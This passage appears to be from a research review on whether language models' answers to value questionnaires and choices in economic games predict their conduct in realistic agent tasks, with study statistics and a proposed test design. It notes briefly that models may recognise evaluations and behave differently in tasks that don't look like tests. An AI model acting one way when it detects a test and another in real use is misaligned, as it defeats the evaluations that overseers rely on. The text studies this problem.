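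One reason is that a model can recognise what the questions measure, such as when several statements concern kindness, and endorse them all. When the researchers made the purpose of the statements less obvious, the models answered less consistently. People's questionnaire scores did predict which responses they found similar to their own thinking, which is evidence against the possibility that the questionnaires and the everyday requests simply measure different things.

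Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, compared what 24 models said about their altruism with their choices in 17 hypothetical dilemmas, some of which involved splitting $10. The models scored 77.5% on the questionnaire and chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. Andric concludes that most models overestimate their altruism, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is an average level of agreement with statements, rescaled from a seven-point scale, and the second is a share of choices. The correlation between the two measures, which avoids this problem, was 0.36, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.66, so self-reports could be useless or moderately informative.

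Other comparisons also find a mismatch. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into scenarios in which a model recommends one of two actions. It reports a considerable gap between stated values and recommendations. In *Social Priors* (2026), researchers trained some copies of a model to be prosocial and others to be antisocial. The antisocial copies reported less trust on a questionnaire than the original model, but sent more money in trust games where they knew nothing about the partner's past behaviour.

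The purpose of an ordinary dictator game is about as obvious as that of a questionnaire. A model that recognises several games as tests of fairness may choose to share in all of them but behave differently in tasks that don't look like tests.

### Bargaining in ordinary language

GLEE, a platform for economic games played in ordinary language, has tasks closer to commercial work. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) describes GLEE's three types of game. In bargaining, two players take turns making offers until they agree on a division. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller propose prices for one item, and either can leave and trade with somebody else for no gain. In persuasion, a seller and a buyer play 20 rounds. The seller profits from every sale whatever the product's quality, so the buyer has reason to doubt the seller's recommendations.

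In *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the researchers' five agents, which combined fixed rules with Claude Sonnet 5, played 298,357 games in 15 days. The researchers labelled opponents by their behaviour, using terms such as "assertive" and "competitive-hardline". They classified the opponent as hardline in 45% of negotiation games, but in only 11% of bargaining games and 10% of persuasion games. Because these percentages aren't broken down by individual opponent, they can't show whether an agent that bargains hard over a price also does so when dividing a sum.

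The main experiment tested whether detailed information about an opponent's behaviour helps an agent. One version of the agents could use a summary of the situation and the opponent's conduct so far, while the other could not. The comparison covered only games where the opponent had already behaved in line with the most common label for that type of game. It therefore measures how much the details help beyond the label, but not how much the label itself helps. Agents were scored from 0 to 100 relative to others in the same role and situation.

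| Game | Games with and without the details | Difference in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 17 and 21 | +2.5 | −13.1 to 18.6 |
| Negotiation | 50 and 50 | +1.9 | −8.4 to 12.2 |
| Persuasion, choice of strategy only | 46 and 34 | −1.5 | −13.0 to 10.2 |
| Persuasion, messages and purchases too | 93 and 101 | +7.3 | −0.4 to 15.0 |

Every interval includes zero, so the details may have helped, made no difference or done some harm. Confirming a benefit of 2.5 points in bargaining would take roughly 3,000 eligible games, and there were only 38. The result in the last row looks most promising, but the two versions also generated replies differently, so the details may not explain the difference. The researchers also stopped that experiment after 866 of the 1,000 planned games. In a separate simulation, the details raised the average score slightly in negotiation, lowered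 it slightly in bargaining and made almost no difference in persuasion.

A similar experiment could test whether a game profile is useful. Researchers could give some negotiators their opponent's trust-game score beforehand and give others no score, or a different agent's score. If negotiators did better with the real scores, those scores would contain useful information about how agents behave outside the trust game.

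### Designing a decisive test

A more direct study could use 80 models, eight from each of ten developers. Affonso's cooperation rates for 25 models could provide a starting point, but a study of only 25 models would give an imprecise answer. Small samples can also mislead, as they did in Andric's work. He also tested whether models associated altruistic words with positive ones, and in a pilot with eight models this association correlated with their choices at −0.63. In the full study of 24 models, the correlation was +0.22.

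Each model would play eight roles: dictator, dictator with an option to take money, both roles in the trust game, both roles in the ultimatum game, contributor to a public good, and second mover in a prisoner's dilemma. The researchers would vary the payoffs, write ten versions of each game, and run each version three times, for a total of 19,200 plays. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* also uses multiple versions of each game, on a larger scale. The researchers would score sharing separately from rejecting unfair offers.

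The same models would then work on three tasks that don't mention games or experiments:

- **Negotiating a purchase.** The agent buys parts for a client, and the supplier accidentally leaves a charge off the quotation. Researchers record whether the agent points out the error and whether it invents rival offers. Agreeing to a higher price wouldn't count as fairness, because the client would pay for it.
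- **Sharing a resource.** Two agents need web searches to finish separate reports, but they share a limited allowance. Researchers record how many searches each agent leaves for the other.
- **Reporting a mistake.** After delivering a report, the agent receives information showing that one of its figures was wrong. Researchers record whether it tells the user.

Researchers would have to publish their predictions before running the tasks, to avoid the after-the-fact explanations that Navarro-Martinez and Pirla warn about. Sharing in the games should predict how many searches an agent leaves for the other agent, and returning money in the trust game should predict honesty towards the supplier. Neither is obviously related to reporting a mistake. If game scores predicted all three equally well, the likely explanation would be something broader than generosity, such as general capability or a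 tendency to do what developers consider good behaviour. Even if the predictions held, games about dividing money wouldn't test some dispositions that matter in practice, such as staying within the scope a user has authorised.

With 20 versions of each task and three runs of each version, the 80 models would complete 14,400 runs. Even if behaviour correlates at only 0.2 between versions of a task, the average over 20 versions has a reliability of 0.83. If the game scores have a reliability of 0.80, a perfect underlying relation would appear as a correlation of about 0.82, so measurement error could not explain a result near zero.

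Researchers should give the models the same system prompt in the games and the tasks, then repeat part of the study with a different prompt in the tasks. This would show whether predictions from the games also hold for other agents that use the same model.

A reasonable standard for success would be an uncorrected correlation of at least 0.5 between how much agents share in the games and how many searches they leave for others, with a 95% interval entirely above the human average of 0.14. At a correlation of 0.5, an agent that shares more than another in the games has about a two-in-three chance of also leaving more searches.

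Related models make the result less precise. Suppose that having the same developer accounts for 40% of the variation in both the game scores and the task scores. The 80 models would then provide about as much information about the correlation as 38 independent models. The possible results would look like this:

| Observed correlation | Approximate 95% interval | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 to 0.71 | Meets the standard |
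| 0.3 | −0.02 to 0.57 | Leaves the question open |
| 0.1 | −0.23 to 0.41 | Makes a true correlation of 0.5 unlikely |

Game scores should also improve on predictions made from simpler information, such as a model's release date. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of −0.68 between a model's release date and its "responsible" score, which shows how strongly behaviour can differ between generations. Game scores and task scores could therefore be correlated only because newer models differ from older ones in both. Researchers should check whether game scores still improve predictions after accounting for a model's developer, release date and general capability, and whether predictions based on nine developers' models also work for a tenth developer's models.

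Even a correlation of 0.5 between game results and behaviour in other tasks would reduce the typical error in predicting an agent's average behaviour in those tasks by only about 13%, compared with predicting the same average for every agent. That could help a company choose between two agents, but the company would still have to test the chosen agent in its own tasks.
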